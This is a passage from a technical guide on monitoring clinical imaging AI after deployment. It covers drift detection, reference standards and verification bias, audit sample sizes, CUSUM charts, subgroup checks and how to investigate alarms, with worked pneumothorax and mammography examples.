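After the alarm, the AUC fell for an enlarged heart but rose for lung opacity and atelectasis. The alarm made no difference for pneumothorax, although the AUC had varied so much in the reference period that its normal range was very wide. Merkow and colleagues describe a high score as a sensitive but not specific sign of changed performance. That overstates its sensitivity for an enlarged heart, because the AUC was outside its normal range in 29 percent of the windows with a low score.

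The percentages also come from a single event at one hospital. Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 days, so the hundreds of windows are not independent observations. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, which has applied for a patent covering parts of the method.

A combined score can also hide the measure that matters most. View position plausibly explained the AI's trouble with enlarged hearts, but MMC+ gave it the smallest weight of all 17 fields, 0.0008 out of a total of 1. With the published weights and scaling, a rise in front-to-back views from 20 to 40 percent adds only about 0.03 to the combined score. The weights came from the last three months of 2019, and a field that hardly varied then could not show much connection with accuracy. The owner should be able to see each component as well as the total.

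Scoring each location separately helps for the same reason as charting its flag rate separately. In the emergency department, the score rose and stayed high. In an operating room at an outpatient centre, X-rays became less frequent and then stopped for 50 days, but the images showed no lasting drift after imaging resumed.

After a lasting change, the hospital can choose a new reference period. When Merkow and colleagues used October to December 2020 as the reference, the score returned to its normal range. But this would have happened even if the AI were no longer accurate on the new images. The hospital should therefore check the AI against diagnoses from the new period before using it as a reference.

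### Alarms without harm

Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, directly examined whether alarms correspond to worse performance. They altered a set of 2,000 chest X-rays in 30 ways, using ten types of change, including brightness, noise, blur and rotation, at three strengths each. For each alteration and each of two public AI models for chest X-rays, they used MMD to compare 200 altered images with 200 reference images.

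The test on image features raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases, and the test on outputs in 52 percent. On unaltered images, each test raised only one or two alarms in 30 attempts, so frequent false alarms cannot explain the high rate for features.

The researchers then constructed changes to the features that could not affect the outputs. The last step in these models calculates the outputs z from the features h as a weighted sum, z = Wh + b. Adding a change δ to the features leaves the outputs the same if Wδ = 0, because then W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b. For example, in a toy model with two features and a score of 3h₁ + 0h₂, changing h₂ does not change the score. The real models have 1,024 features and only 18 outputs, so many such changes exist. The feature test raised an alarm for all six changes they tried, while the output test raised none.

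Output tests are not always better than feature tests, but they did better when Badea and colleagues deliberately shifted the outputs of two other models at three strengths. The output test detected four of these six shifts, and the feature test detected none. A feature test can therefore raise an alarm about something the AI ignores and miss a change that affects its answers.

The study's main weakness is the quality of the first two models, which had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71. The researchers kept them although they had set a minimum of 0.75 in advance. The two additional models had AUCs of about 0.77 and showed a similar pattern, with feature alarms in 57 of 60 cases and output alarms in 36.

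All the changes were also synthetic. Blurring an image differs from replacing a detector, and the researchers made the output-neutral changes by editing the features, not the images. A real scanner upgrade would probably change some outputs. The alarm rates of 97 and 52 percent are therefore poor predictions of the rates in a hospital, but the algebra holds for any model with the same kind of final step.

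Real scanners can produce a similar mismatch. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a tumour-detection AI on microscope images from five hospitals. Three used the same scanner and served as the reference. The other two each used a different scanner, and images from both differed from the reference by about 25 times the normal variation in MMD. The AUC fell by about 0.25 at one of these hospitals but rose slightly at the other. Another distance measure showed a shift about twice as large at the hospital where the AUC rose as at the one where it fell, so the size of the drift did not indicate which hospital had the problem.

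### Ensemble monitors

An ensemble monitor runs several other AI models on the same examination and counts how many agree with the product in use. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that uses five models to check an FDA-cleared product that detects bleeding inside the skull on CT. The monitor needs only the product's output, so it works with commercial software whose internal calculations are secret.

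The results for 2,919 head CT studies were:

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one model disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement is a useful warning, because the product was wrong about four times as often when at least one model disagreed. But in 138 of its 592 errors, or 23 percent, all five models made the same mistake. Most of these errors involved very small bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. A radiologist who relaxed after seeing full agreement would be most likely to miss these errors.

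The monitor also worked less well for scans that the product classified as negative, where an error means a missed bleed. Fang and colleagues warned the radiologist about a negative result only if all five models gave the opposite result. When 5 percent of patients had a bleed, false alarms affected 1.4 percent of cases. Accuracy could improve by at most 0.41 percent (relative), because 98 percent of the product's negative results were already correct at that prevalence.

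The study measured confidence in individual scans, not drift. A hospital could plot the weekly share of scans with disagreements for each scanner and investigate any sudden rise. This method would fail if a scanner upgrade affected all six models in the same way, because they would continue to agree. An ensemble also takes a lot of data to build. Fang and colleagues trained theirs on 18,370 studies and found that the benefit of extra data levelled off only after about 10,000. Most hospitals would have to get an ensemble from a supplier and then monitor that software as well.

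### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

Some methods go further and estimate accuracy from the scores alone. The simplest version assumes good calibration. The sum of the scores is then an estimate of the number of diseased patients, and:

estimated sensitivity = sum of scores of flagged patients ÷ sum of all scores

In the earlier example of 1,000 chest X-rays with 100 pneumothoraces, if the 135 flagged X-rays have an average score of 0.67 and the other 865 have an average of 0.012, the method estimates about 90 pneumothoraces among the flagged X-rays and 10 among the rest. The estimated sensitivity is therefore 90 percent, which is correct.

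Now suppose new image processing raises the scores. The AI flags 300 X-rays with an average score of 0.60, and the other 700 average 0.02. The method estimates 180 pneumothoraces among the flagged X-rays and 14 among the rest, for a sensitivity of 93 percent and a positive predictive value of 60 percent. But the patients are the same, so there are still only 100 pneumothoraces. At least 200 of the 300 flags must be wrong, so the true positive predictive value is 33 percent at most. The estimate fails because it is calculated from the scores that the new processing distorted.

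More elaborate methods weaken the assumption but do not remove it. Badea and colleagues mention work by Flühmann and colleagues that estimates the full table of right and wrong answers for chest X-rays without diagnoses. They warn that such methods can fail when a shift changes only the scores or only the errors. They also trained a second model to predict the AI's errors, but it explained only 6 to 8 percent of the variation, which they considered too weak for a fair test of the approach.

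In their experiments, a much simpler signal, the average change in the AI's predicted probabilities, did better at predicting how much the AI's Brier score would worsen. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, so it reflects calibration as well as ranking. The typical error of the prediction was 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for assuming the average harm seen with other types of change. For loss of AUC, however, the same signal did worse than that assumption, and image features did better. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of deterioration to predict before choosing a signal.

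Guan and Zhou used the AI's confidence instead. At the hospital where accuracy fell, the predicted probabilities clustered around 0.5, so the AI could barely separate tumour from normal tissue. At the hospital where accuracy held up, the probabilities stayed further apart. An indicator based on this pattern closely followed the loss of accuracy, but it was tested on only two new hospitals and would not detect an AI that made errors with high confidence.

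Until these methods have succeeded on several real scanner changes, a hospital should use their results only to decide which examinations to check first. It should not report them to a committee as measured sensitivity.

### What an alarm means

An alarm means that recent examinations or outputs differ from the baseline by more than chance would usually produce. It does not show that the AI has become less accurate or identify the cause of the difference. The next step is to compare the AI's outputs with diagnoses in a sample of the affected examinations, not to retrain the AI or change its threshold.

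A large jump in the flag rate can cause harm before anyone knows whether accuracy has changed. If the AI suddenly flags 40 percent of emergency X-rays, the most urgent patients no longer stand out on the reading list. The hospital may need to suspend the AI on the affected scanner before investigating, which reverses the usual order.

The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that the software is still performing well. The flag rate can stay the same despite concept drift or less accurate ranking of examinations, and a small department may not have enough examinations to detect even a substantial change. Hospitals with the same scanner model can partly make up for small numbers by pooling their figures.

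Most departments could reasonably start with an alert for new values in the software and processing fields, a weekly chart of each scanner's flag rate and a monthly Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each scanner's scores. Feature tests suit suppliers and large centres better, because they have enough images and the staff to investigate alarms that are often harmless.

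## Measuring accuracy over time

An AI's flag rate can stay normal while its accuracy falls, so the hospital has to compare the AI's answers with a reference standard often enough to notice a decline. The correct answers may not be known for years, and doctors may have reached them with the AI's help.

### Five sources of correct answers

| Source | Typical delay | Cost to the hospital | Main bias |
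|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | Hours to days | Low | The radiologist may have seen the AI's answer, and the report omits anything both of them missed |
| Expert review | Days to weeks | High, because specialists must reread images | Experts disagree, and some disease is invisible on the image |
| Pathology | Days to weeks | Low, because the laboratory does the work for patient care anyway | Covers only patients whom a doctor chose to biopsy |
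| Follow-up | Weeks to years | Moderate | Patients move away, and disease found later may not have been there at first |
| Disease registry | Months to years | Low per patient once the hospital has permission and a data link | Records can be incomplete, and many conditions have no registry |

The Royal College of Radiologists prefers to check AI results against pathology or the patient's final outcome, but accepts the radiology report or follow-up imaging as a substitute. The choice depends on the disease. Pathology suits cancer but is little use for pneumothorax, where the best evidence is often a second reading by an expert or a CT scan from the same day. A cancer registry is most useful for patients the hospital no longer follows, such as a woman who has a negative mammogram at one hospital and is later diagnosed with cancer at another. *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI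 in daily use, took its outcomes from routine records, and their availability varied from task to task.

Pathology results can be very misleading if the AI influences who gets a biopsy, even though they seem the most trustworthy source. Suppose 100 patients each have a cancerous lung nodule and the AI marks 80 of the nodules as suspicious, for a true sensitivity of 80 percent. If doctors biopsy 90 percent of the marked nodules and 30 percent of the others, pathology confirms 72 cancers that the AI marked and 6 that it did not. Verification bias, as statisticians call this effect, raises the apparent sensitivity to 72 ÷ 78, or 92 percent.

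A hospital can correct for unequal biopsy rates by dividing each count by the chance of a biopsy, which gives 72 ÷ 0.9 = 80 marked cancers and 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 unmarked ones. This method, called inverse probability weighting, works only if the hospital knows why some patients had a biopsy and others did not. If doctors chose the most worrying of the unmarked nodules, the correction would overstate the number of missed cancers. If they biopsied none of the unmarked nodules, no correction could estimate how many cancers were missed.

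### Reports written with the AI's help

The radiology report is the easiest reference standard to obtain, and Chow and colleagues found that it is the one radiologists use most often. But once the AI is in clinical use, the radiologist sees its output before writing the report, so the report may not be an independent check on the AI's accuracy.

In the earlier table of 1,000 chest X-rays, the AI missed 10 of 100 pneumothoraces and raised 45 false alarms, so it would disagree with a perfect, independent radiologist 55 times. If radiologists who could see the AI's output overlooked 5 of the 10 pneumothoraces it missed and accepted 10 of its 45 false alarms, they would disagree with it only 40 times, even though its accuracy was the same.

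| | Independent reports | Reports influenced by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothoraces in the reports | 100 | 105 |
| Of these, flagged by the AI | 90 | 100 |
| Apparent sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 67% | 74% |
| Disagreements | 55 | 40 |

The AI has not changed, and 15 patients now have a wrong report, yet every figure in the audit has improved.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, looked for this kind of influence at two NHS trusts, using archived chest X-rays. At each trust, four readers accepted or rejected the AI's output on 18 X-rays in each of ten sessions over three months. Agreement did not rise at the first trust, where the readers were mostly experienced reporting radiographers working in dedicated sessions. It rose from about 70 to about 83 percent, as estimated from the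 statistical model, at the second trust, where trainee radiologists fitted the sessions around clinical duties.

The abstract's suggestion that the rise reflects automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement, is too strong. The study had no reference standard, so the trainees may instead have learned when the AI was right, as Luis and colleagues acknowledge later in the paper. No individual reader's record crossed its control limit either. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

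The hospital can keep the reference standard independent by asking radiologists to record an opinion before they see the AI result. If that slows the work too much, a second radiologist can reread a random sample of scans without seeing the AI result or the original report.

### The Royal College's pneumothorax audit

The Royal College sets out an audit that begins before the AI can influence anyone:

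1. Run the AI in shadow mode and save its results with the radiology reports.
2. Use language software to find reports that mention a pneumothorax, excluding negative phrases such as "no pneumothorax".
3. Match each report to the AI's result.
4. Have an expert radiologist review every disagreement and decide who was right.
5. Calculate sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values.
6. Repeat the audit after the AI goes live, and check whether emergency doctors had noted the pneumothorax before the radiologist's report was available.

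The shadow phase also gives the "enhanced detection rate", which is the share of confirmed pneumothoraces that the AI flagged and the original report missed. If experts confirm 100 pneumothoraces and the AI flagged 3 that the reports missed, the rate is 3 percent. This calculation no longer works after the AI goes live, because nobody knows what the radiologist would have written without the AI.

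Expert review of disagreements matters partly because language software makes mistakes. If the software incorrectly identified a pneumothorax in 1 percent of the 900 negative reports, it would add 9 nonexistent cases. The AI would correctly have left almost all of them unflagged, so its apparent sensitivity would fall from 90 to 83 percent. Some radiologists whom Chow and colleagues interviewed were unsure whether such software was accurate enough for this work.

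The protocol cannot detect errors that the AI and the radiologist's report share. If both miss a pneumothorax, the audit counts the X-ray as a true negative. Three such cases among the 1,000 X-rays would lower the true sensitivity from 90 to 87 percent (90 of 103) without changing the audit result. The hospital should therefore also review a random sample of X-rays that both the AI and the radiologist called negative.

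The Royal College suggests that a hospital tracking changes over time may not need a full expert review, provided it always uses the same method. Omitting the review is reasonable when comparing one live period with another, although growing reliance on the AI could still distort the trend. It is not safe when comparing the shadow phase with the live phase, even with the same method, because radiologists can see the AI's answers only in the live phase.

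For departments without language software, the guidance offers a simpler audit that reviews only the X-rays the AI flagged. This measures the positive predictive value but cannot find a missed pneumothorax, and it can make a deteriorating AI look better. If a new X-ray detector lowers all the AI's scores, the AI might flag 70 of the 100 pneumothoraces instead of 90 and raise 25 false alarms instead of 45. The positive predictive value would rise from 67 to 74 percent while the number of misses tripled. A small department can avoid this problem by also reviewing every report that mentions a pneumothorax, which a simple text search can find.

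Whichever version it uses, the hospital must keep the AI's results long enough to audit them. Luis and colleagues lost two of their three analyses at the second trust because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days.

### Is a rise from 3 to 8 percent real?

The Royal College gives an example of disagreement rising from 3 to 8 percent but does not say how many cases it involved, and the strength of the evidence depends on that number.

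With 100 cases in each audit, disagreements rise from 3 to 8. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, shows that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 21 percent of the time. With 200 cases in each audit, disagreements rise from 6 to 16, and the probability falls to 4.6 percent, just under the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

Even audits of 200 cases are too small to be reliable. If the true rate rose from 3 to 8 percent, the difference between two audits of that size would reach the 5-percentage-point limit only about half the time, because the measured rise is often smaller than the true one. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise, each audit needs about 350 cases. The time this takes depends on what counts as a case. A busy emergency department can collect 350 chest X-rays in two weeks, but a hospital with five confirmed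 pneumothoraces a month would need almost six years to collect that many.

The Royal College's response, a case review and closer monitoring, is still sensible with 100 cases, because reviewing eight X-rays takes less than an hour. Suspending the AI or asking the manufacturer to change it would need better evidence, or a review showing that the disagreements had put patients at risk.

### How many patients with disease are enough

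The number of patients with disease usually limits how well a hospital can measure sensitivity. To estimate a proportion p to within a margin d, with 95 percent confidence, it needs approximately:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Estimating a sensitivity near 90 percent to within five percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, requires 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.0025, or 139 cancers. A screening service that examines 1,000 women a month and finds 8 cancers per 1,000 women will need about 17 months to collect them. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would take four times as long.

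Specificity is much easier to measure than sensitivity. The service needs about 1,825 women without cancer to measure a specificity near 95 percent to within one percentage point, and it examines that many in less than two months. A monthly report can therefore contain a precise specificity and a sensitivity too imprecise to be of much use, so it should give both with confidence intervals.

Over seventeen months, the manufacturer could also release several new versions, or the hospital could replace a mammography machine. An average over that period could combine results from a good version and a bad one, so the service should record the AI version and machine used for every cancer.

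### Reviewing more of the informative cases

A hospital can reduce the expert time needed to find patients with disease, although it cannot make those patients arrive sooner. Most missed disease is likely to be in examinations that score just below the software's threshold, so experts can review more of these and fewer with very low scores. The hospital must then reweight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

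In 12 weeks, the pneumothorax AI from the earlier examples processes 3,000 chest X-rays. The table shows an invented review of 636 of them.

| AI score | X-rays | Reviewed | Weight | Pneumothoraces found | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more (flagged) | 405 | 81 | 5 | 54 | 270 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 300 | 300 | 1 | 22 | 22 |
| Below 0.2 | 2,295 | 255 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

The weight is the number of X-rays in the band divided by the number reviewed. Without weights, the AI appears to have found 54 of 77 pneumothoraces, or 70 percent. The weighted estimate is 270 of 301, or 90 percent. The unweighted figure is far too low because the experts reviewed every X-ray just below the threshold but only a fifth of those above it.

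The arithmetic is the same as in the correction for biopsies, but here the hospital chose the sampling rates, so it knows them exactly. It must still pick the X-rays in each band at random.

The weak point of the estimate is the lowest band, where the one pneumothorax the experts found counts as nine. If they had found none, the estimate would have been 92 percent, and if they had found two, 87 percent. Even when a random sample of n cases contains no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n, an approximation known as the rule of three. For 255 X-rays, that is 1.2 percent, or 27 missed pneumothoraces in the whole band.

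At a minute per X-ray, the review takes less than 11 hours, compared with 50 for the full set. The experts should read the X-rays in mixed order without seeing the scores, because a reader who knows that a score is low may look less carefully.

### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

Separate audits waste information, because each one starts again from zero. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart carries small deviations forward from week to week, so a modest but lasting change eventually stands out. For a measure that should not rise, such as the disagreement rate, the formula is:

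Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − K)

Here xₜ is this week's rate, μ₀ is the baseline and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit H. Because S cannot go below zero, a run of good weeks does not build up a negative total that could hide a later problem.

With a baseline of 3 percent, an allowance of 2.5 percentage points and a limit of 10 points, a normal week contributes 3 − 3 − 2.5 = −2.5, so S stays at zero. If the true rate rises to 8 percent, each week contributes 8 − 3 − 2.5 = 2.5 points on average. At that rate, S reaches 10 in the fourth week and passes the limit in the fifth, at 12.5. The allowance is half the rise the hospital wants to detect, which is the usual choice.

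Results vary from week to week, so the alarm may come earlier or later. If the department checks 50 cases a week, the alarm still takes about five weeks on average, and a false alarm should occur once every 20 to 30 years. An ordinary control chart with three-sigma limits would detect the same rise about as quickly but would give a false alarm about every five years. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* describes the goal of such a design as keeping false alarms below a chosen rate while detecting changes with as little delay as possible. The free tool described in the *AIM-CU documentation* calculates suitable settings from an acceptable false-alarm rate and estimates the delay.

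Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, tested CUSUM on mammograms from the Emory Breast Imaging Dataset. When the share of examinations that the AI did not flag shifted by 1.5 times its normal standard deviation, the chart raised an alarm after an average of 5 days, with about 293 days between false alarms. With an average of 40 examinations a day, the team expected almost no false alarms in 60 days. The share of unflagged examinations can be tracked without diagnoses, but it does not measure accuracy.

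An earlier paper from the same group, *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models* (2024), did measure accuracy, but only in women without cancer. The researchers ran an AI on 100 cancer-free examinations a day for 60 simulated days, then for another 60 days with a filter that removed noise from the images. Specificity rose from 83.7 to 87.6 percent. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times with different chart settings, expressed in standard deviations (σ) of the daily specificity.

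| Allowance K | Limit H | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 4σ | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 0.5σ | 5σ | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 1σ | 4σ | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
| 1σ | 5σ | 8.9 days | No false alarms |

The 4.1-day delay represents about 410 examinations, which a department doing 250 a week would need more than a week and a half to collect. The change was also large compared with the daily variation. In a separate simulation with a shift of only 0.6σ, the most sensitive settings took 26.5 days to detect it. Because specificity had improved, the alarm alone would not have shown whether patients were worse off. The filter may have made the AI miss more cancers, but the dataset had too few cancers to track sensitivity in the same way.

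CUSUM needs a stable baseline period, and a change in the patient mix can trigger an alarm. A risk-adjusted version accounts for such changes by comparing each result with the one expected for that patient. Luis and colleagues used age and sex to predict how often the AI should report each finding, and set the chart to detect a doubling of the odds. A positive result adds 0.60 to the sum when its expected probability is 10 percent, but only 0.29 when it is 50 percent, because the result is less surprising. Four findings across the two AI products crossed a limit, though some may have done so by chance because the researchers tested many findings without correcting for the number of tests.

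### Subgroups and their small numbers

A stable average can hide poor performance in a minority of patients. If the AI detects 92 percent of cancers in nine-tenths of patients and 72 percent in the rest, its overall sensitivity is 90 percent.

*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used CUSUM to monitor a breast cancer AI as the mix of patients changed. In the Emory data, sensitivity dropped rapidly after even a slight increase in the share of women aged 80 and over. In a dataset from the Radiological Society of North America, changes in the age mix had only small effects. A weakness reported elsewhere therefore may or may not apply to a hospital's own patients.

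Checking a subgroup's accuracy locally is difficult because the subgroup may have few cancers. If it accounts for a tenth of the cancers in the screening service described above, collecting 139 of them would take more than 14 years. Among 10 cancers, an AI with a true sensitivity of 90 percent will miss 3 or more about 7 percent of the time. Checking many subgroups also produces more false alarms, as testing many drift measures does. Some checks may be impossible because imaging records do not always contain complete demographic data, as Chow and colleagues found.

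The hospital should choose two or three subgroups in advance, based on known weaknesses of the product or poor representation in the manufacturer's test data. It can then pool each subgroup's results over several years and review every missed case. Three misses among 10 patients are weak statistical evidence, but if all three have the same cause, such as an implant that hides part of the lung, the hospital can act on that finding.

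### The AI and the radiologist together

When an AI tool assists a radiologist, the patient's care depends on how accurate the two are together. Their combined accuracy can fall even if the tool's own accuracy does not. The table shows an invented example with 100 confirmed pneumothoraces in each of two periods.

| | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged it, radiologist reported it | 89 | 90 |
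| AI flagged it, radiologist dismissed it | 1 | 0 |
| AI missed it, radiologist reported it | 7 | 3 |
| AI missed it, radiologist missed it too | 3 | 7 |
| Sensitivity of the AI | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity of the final report | 96% | 93% |

In the second period, radiologists caught 3 of the AI's 10 misses, compared with 7 of 10 in the first. They may have come to rely on the AI. But with so few cases, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 18 percent of the time, so the hospital would have to combine data from several periods before drawing a conclusion.

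An audit that compares the AI only with the original report cannot provide the bottom row of counts. To find those seven patients, someone has to reread a sample of negative X-rays or follow the patients up. The Royal College also recommends comparing how often radiologists and emergency doctors detect a pneumothorax before and after the AI goes live. This shows whether detection has improved, but other changes in the department during the same months could explain any improvement.

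### Choosing a monitoring design

In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) divide a monitoring design into three choices: what to measure, where the data come from and which statistical test to use. Their example is an AI that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. If doctors arrange extra care for high-risk patients and it prevents their return, the AI's correct warnings look like false alarms.

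A simulation study introduced a sudden loss of accuracy after 500 patients and compared how quickly several charts detected it. Each chart was set to have a 10 percent chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. A naive chart, which did not account for how doctors responded to the predictions, was the fastest when accuracy fell for everyone but among the slowest in some other situations. Of the charts that handled the doctors' response correctly, the fastest checked for overconfident predictions in any subgroup. However, this chart does not track a familiar measure such as the predictive value, and it can raise an alarm because the AI was poorly calibrated in a small group from the start.

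Feng and colleagues also tested assigning treatment at random, with known probabilities that favoured the AI's recommendation less strongly than doctors' own choices did. This reduces but does not remove the AI's influence on who gets extra care. Random assignment sped up detection in some scenarios and slowed it in others. In imaging, the closest equivalent would be to hide the AI's output for a random share of examinations. With a triage tool, some patients would then lose their place at the top of the list, so random rereading is usually easier to justify.

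The readmission study is a simulation outside imaging, so its ranking of the charts may not apply to a pneumothorax tool. Its broader argument does apply, because two hospitals that both monitor accuracy can notice the same fault months apart. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that every monitoring method should have stated error rates and need few confirmed diagnoses. They cite a review in which only 9 percent of FDA-registered healthcare AI tools had a surveillance plan. Before adopting a design, the hospital should therefore write down the smallest decline that matters, how quickly it needs to know and how many false alarms it can investigate, then calculate whether it has enough patients to meet all three requirements.

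### AI that reports normal X-rays alone

Some products can report a chest X-ray as normal without a radiologist. This is currently unlawful in the United Kingdom, where a human must sign the report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*). In the EU, the company Oxipit has a CE mark for such a product.

With autonomous reporting, radiologists no longer report the examinations where a miss would matter most, so the hospital cannot look for disagreements between the AI's results and a radiologist's. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the AI classified as normal. They consider incident reports insufficient because staff report few of the problems that occur with medical devices.

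The selected X-rays should go into the ordinary reading list without a label, so that radiologists read them with their usual care. Nash and colleagues suggest that mixing in normal X-rays could also help radiologists keep their sense of what normal looks like. The hospital and manufacturer first need to agree on a definition of "normal", because studies disagree on whether it includes harmless chronic changes. Without an agreed definition, the audit would count differences in wording as errors.

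The number of X-rays to reread depends on how many the AI reports without a radiologist. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which the AI detected more than 99 percent of abnormal X-rays but recognised only 28 to 67 percent of normal ones. In a department with 600 normal and 400 abnormal chest X-rays a month, an AI that recognised 67 percent of normal X-rays and detected 99 percent of abnormal ones would correctly report about 400 X-rays as normal each month, and wrongly report 4 abnormal ones as normal. If radiologists reread a tenth of the AI's normal reports, they would find about 2 of these errors in six months.

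If sensitivity then fell to 97 percent, rereading would find about seven errors in six months. A rule to investigate after six errors would detect the fall about 70 percent of the time, but by then about 70 patients would have received a wrong normal report. Rereading half of the X-rays, with a limit of nine errors in two months, would detect the fall about 85 percent of the time, but it would use up half of the reading time that the AI was meant to save.

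## Finding the cause of an alarm and choosing the response

A sudden rise in flags or a poor audit result can come from a renamed scan, a scanner upgrade, sicker patients, a new AI version or chance, and each calls for a different response. Guan and colleagues say that applying one standard fix to every decline in performance is like treating a patient without a diagnosis.

If a result has crossed a stop limit in the monitoring plan, the hospital switches the AI off before investigating. Otherwise, staff can check the possible causes in a fixed order, starting with checks that take minutes and can find the simplest faults before anyone asks experts to reread images.

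### The order of investigation

Staff first confirm the signal by recounting the examinations, checking that the monitoring software used the right dates and scanners, and calculating how often chance alone would produce the result. Cook and colleagues list one Mayo Clinic algorithm that runs about 3 times a week and another that runs about 29 times. If examinations arrive at random, the first will have no runs in about one week out of 20, but a week without runs is practically impossible for the second.

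Staff then count the eligible examinations at the scanner, the examinations that reach the AI, the runs that finish and the results that appear in the archive. The fault lies between the first count that drops and the count before it. For example, if the scanner took 250 X-rays and all 250 reached the AI but only 180 runs finished, the fault is in the processing rather than the routing.

If all the counts are normal, staff compare the date of the alarm with the version record and the header fields. Either a new AI version or a scanner upgrade can shift the scores. *Beyond overall accuracy* cites a comparison of two versions of Lunit's chest X-ray AI for tuberculosis, in which the median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. At the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8 to 23.1 percent. Staff can distinguish the two causes by rerunning the stored baseline images, because only a change in the AI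 or its settings alters their scores.

The next step is to split the results by scanner and protocol. Suppose the flag rate in one X-ray room rises from 13.5 to 18 percent, and staff separate the front-to-back views from the standard ones:

| View | Flag rate before and after | Share of X-rays before | Share of X-rays after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.5% | 80% | 50% |
| Front-to-back | 25.5% | 20% | 50% |

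The flag rate for each view is the same as before, so the larger share of front-to-back views explains the whole rise. The hospital should still check the AI's accuracy on those views, because they now make up half the images the AI analyzes.

A difference that coincides with a decline in performance may not be its cause. *The silent trial* describes an AI for kidney images that performed much worse on new patients. These patients were younger than those in the training data (an average of 35 weeks, compared with 61), and their obstruction was more often on the right side. Their images also looked different, even though they were prepared the same way. When the researchers adjusted the model for age and side, its AUC improved only slightly, so those two differences probably did not cause most of the decline.

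Scanning a phantom, an artificial object that imitates a patient, eliminates differences between patients. *Inconsistency of AI in intracranial aneurysm detection with varying dose* describes scans of a phantom with three brain aneurysms at different CT doses and with two reconstruction methods. With iterative reconstruction, a commercial AI gave inconsistent results below 8 milligrays. With filtered back projection, an older method, its results were inconsistent below 7 and above 14 milligrays. Neuroradiologists could see all three aneurysms at every dose above 2 milligrays. A phantom can therefore show that a scan setting affects the AI, even if radiologists would not notice a difference. It cannot measure sensitivity in real patients, because it represents only one patient.

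Results can also differ by user. *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, a study of AI that outlines organs for radiotherapy, suggests reporting results separately for each user. Over-reliance on the AI may be easier to see in individual results than in a departmental average.

Experts then review individual cases. They need to see both the AI's errors and examinations it handled correctly, in mixed order. If 8 of 10 missed pneumothoraces come from patients with a chest drain, the experts can't tell whether drains are linked to the misses until someone counts how many patients had drains among those whose pneumothoraces the AI found.

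The model itself is the last possible cause to check. Because the model is fixed, any weakness in it has usually been present since installation and shows up only when the images or patients change.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Check that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance or a monitoring fault | One unusual period and no matching event | Recount, then look at the next period |
| Routing failure | Runs drop to zero while scanning continues | Compare the header with the routing rule |
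| Processing failure | Images arrive but runs stop or take far too long | Compare the images that fail with those that succeed |
| New AI version or setting | Scores move on every scanner at the same time | Rerun the stored baseline images |
| Scanner or image processing | Scores move on one machine from a particular date | Compare header fields and run the same examination through old and new processing |
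| Different patients | The mix of ages, views or referrals changes, often on several scanners | Compare similar patients before and after |
| New disease or definition | Scores look normal but disagreements with the reference standard rise | Review cases under the old and new definitions |
| Different use | Unusual activity from one person or group | Split by user and ask them |
| Weakness in the model | Errors share a visible feature and also occur in older examinations | Expert review of errors and correct results |

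Several causes can act together. For example, a hospital may install a new scanner in a new clinic, so the images and the patients change on the same day.

### The Mayo Clinic's monitoring programme

Mayo's radiology AI team started in 2019 but began systematic monitoring only in the spring of 2024. Before that, the team often heard about missing results from radiologists, and the gaps delayed the radiologists' reports. The team's 17 algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week in total, and a body-composition tool accounts for nearly four-fifths of those runs. The team charts each algorithm separately because a chart of the total would barely change if one of the less-used algorithms stopped.

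| How often | What staff check |
|---|---|
| Daily | Automatic alerts about technical failures and high memory use, and problem tickets from users |
| Weekly | Run counts, failures, acquisition settings and patient characteristics, with control charts and statistical tests |
| Yearly | Image settings in successful and failed runs, feedback from users, and parts of the monitoring plan itself |

A run count shows whether images are reaching an algorithm, but it overstates how much people use the results, because the router sends images automatically. For four algorithms, the team also counts how often radiologists accept, reject or send back a result. These counts can understate use, because a radiologist can look at a result without clicking anything.

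### Three investigations at Mayo

The algorithm that maps nerve fibres in the brain normally runs about 29 times a week. When the count fell to zero, staff searched for scan series with the description the routing rule required and found none. The MRI technologists confirmed that the description had changed. IT support staff ran the algorithm on request until engineers updated the rule.

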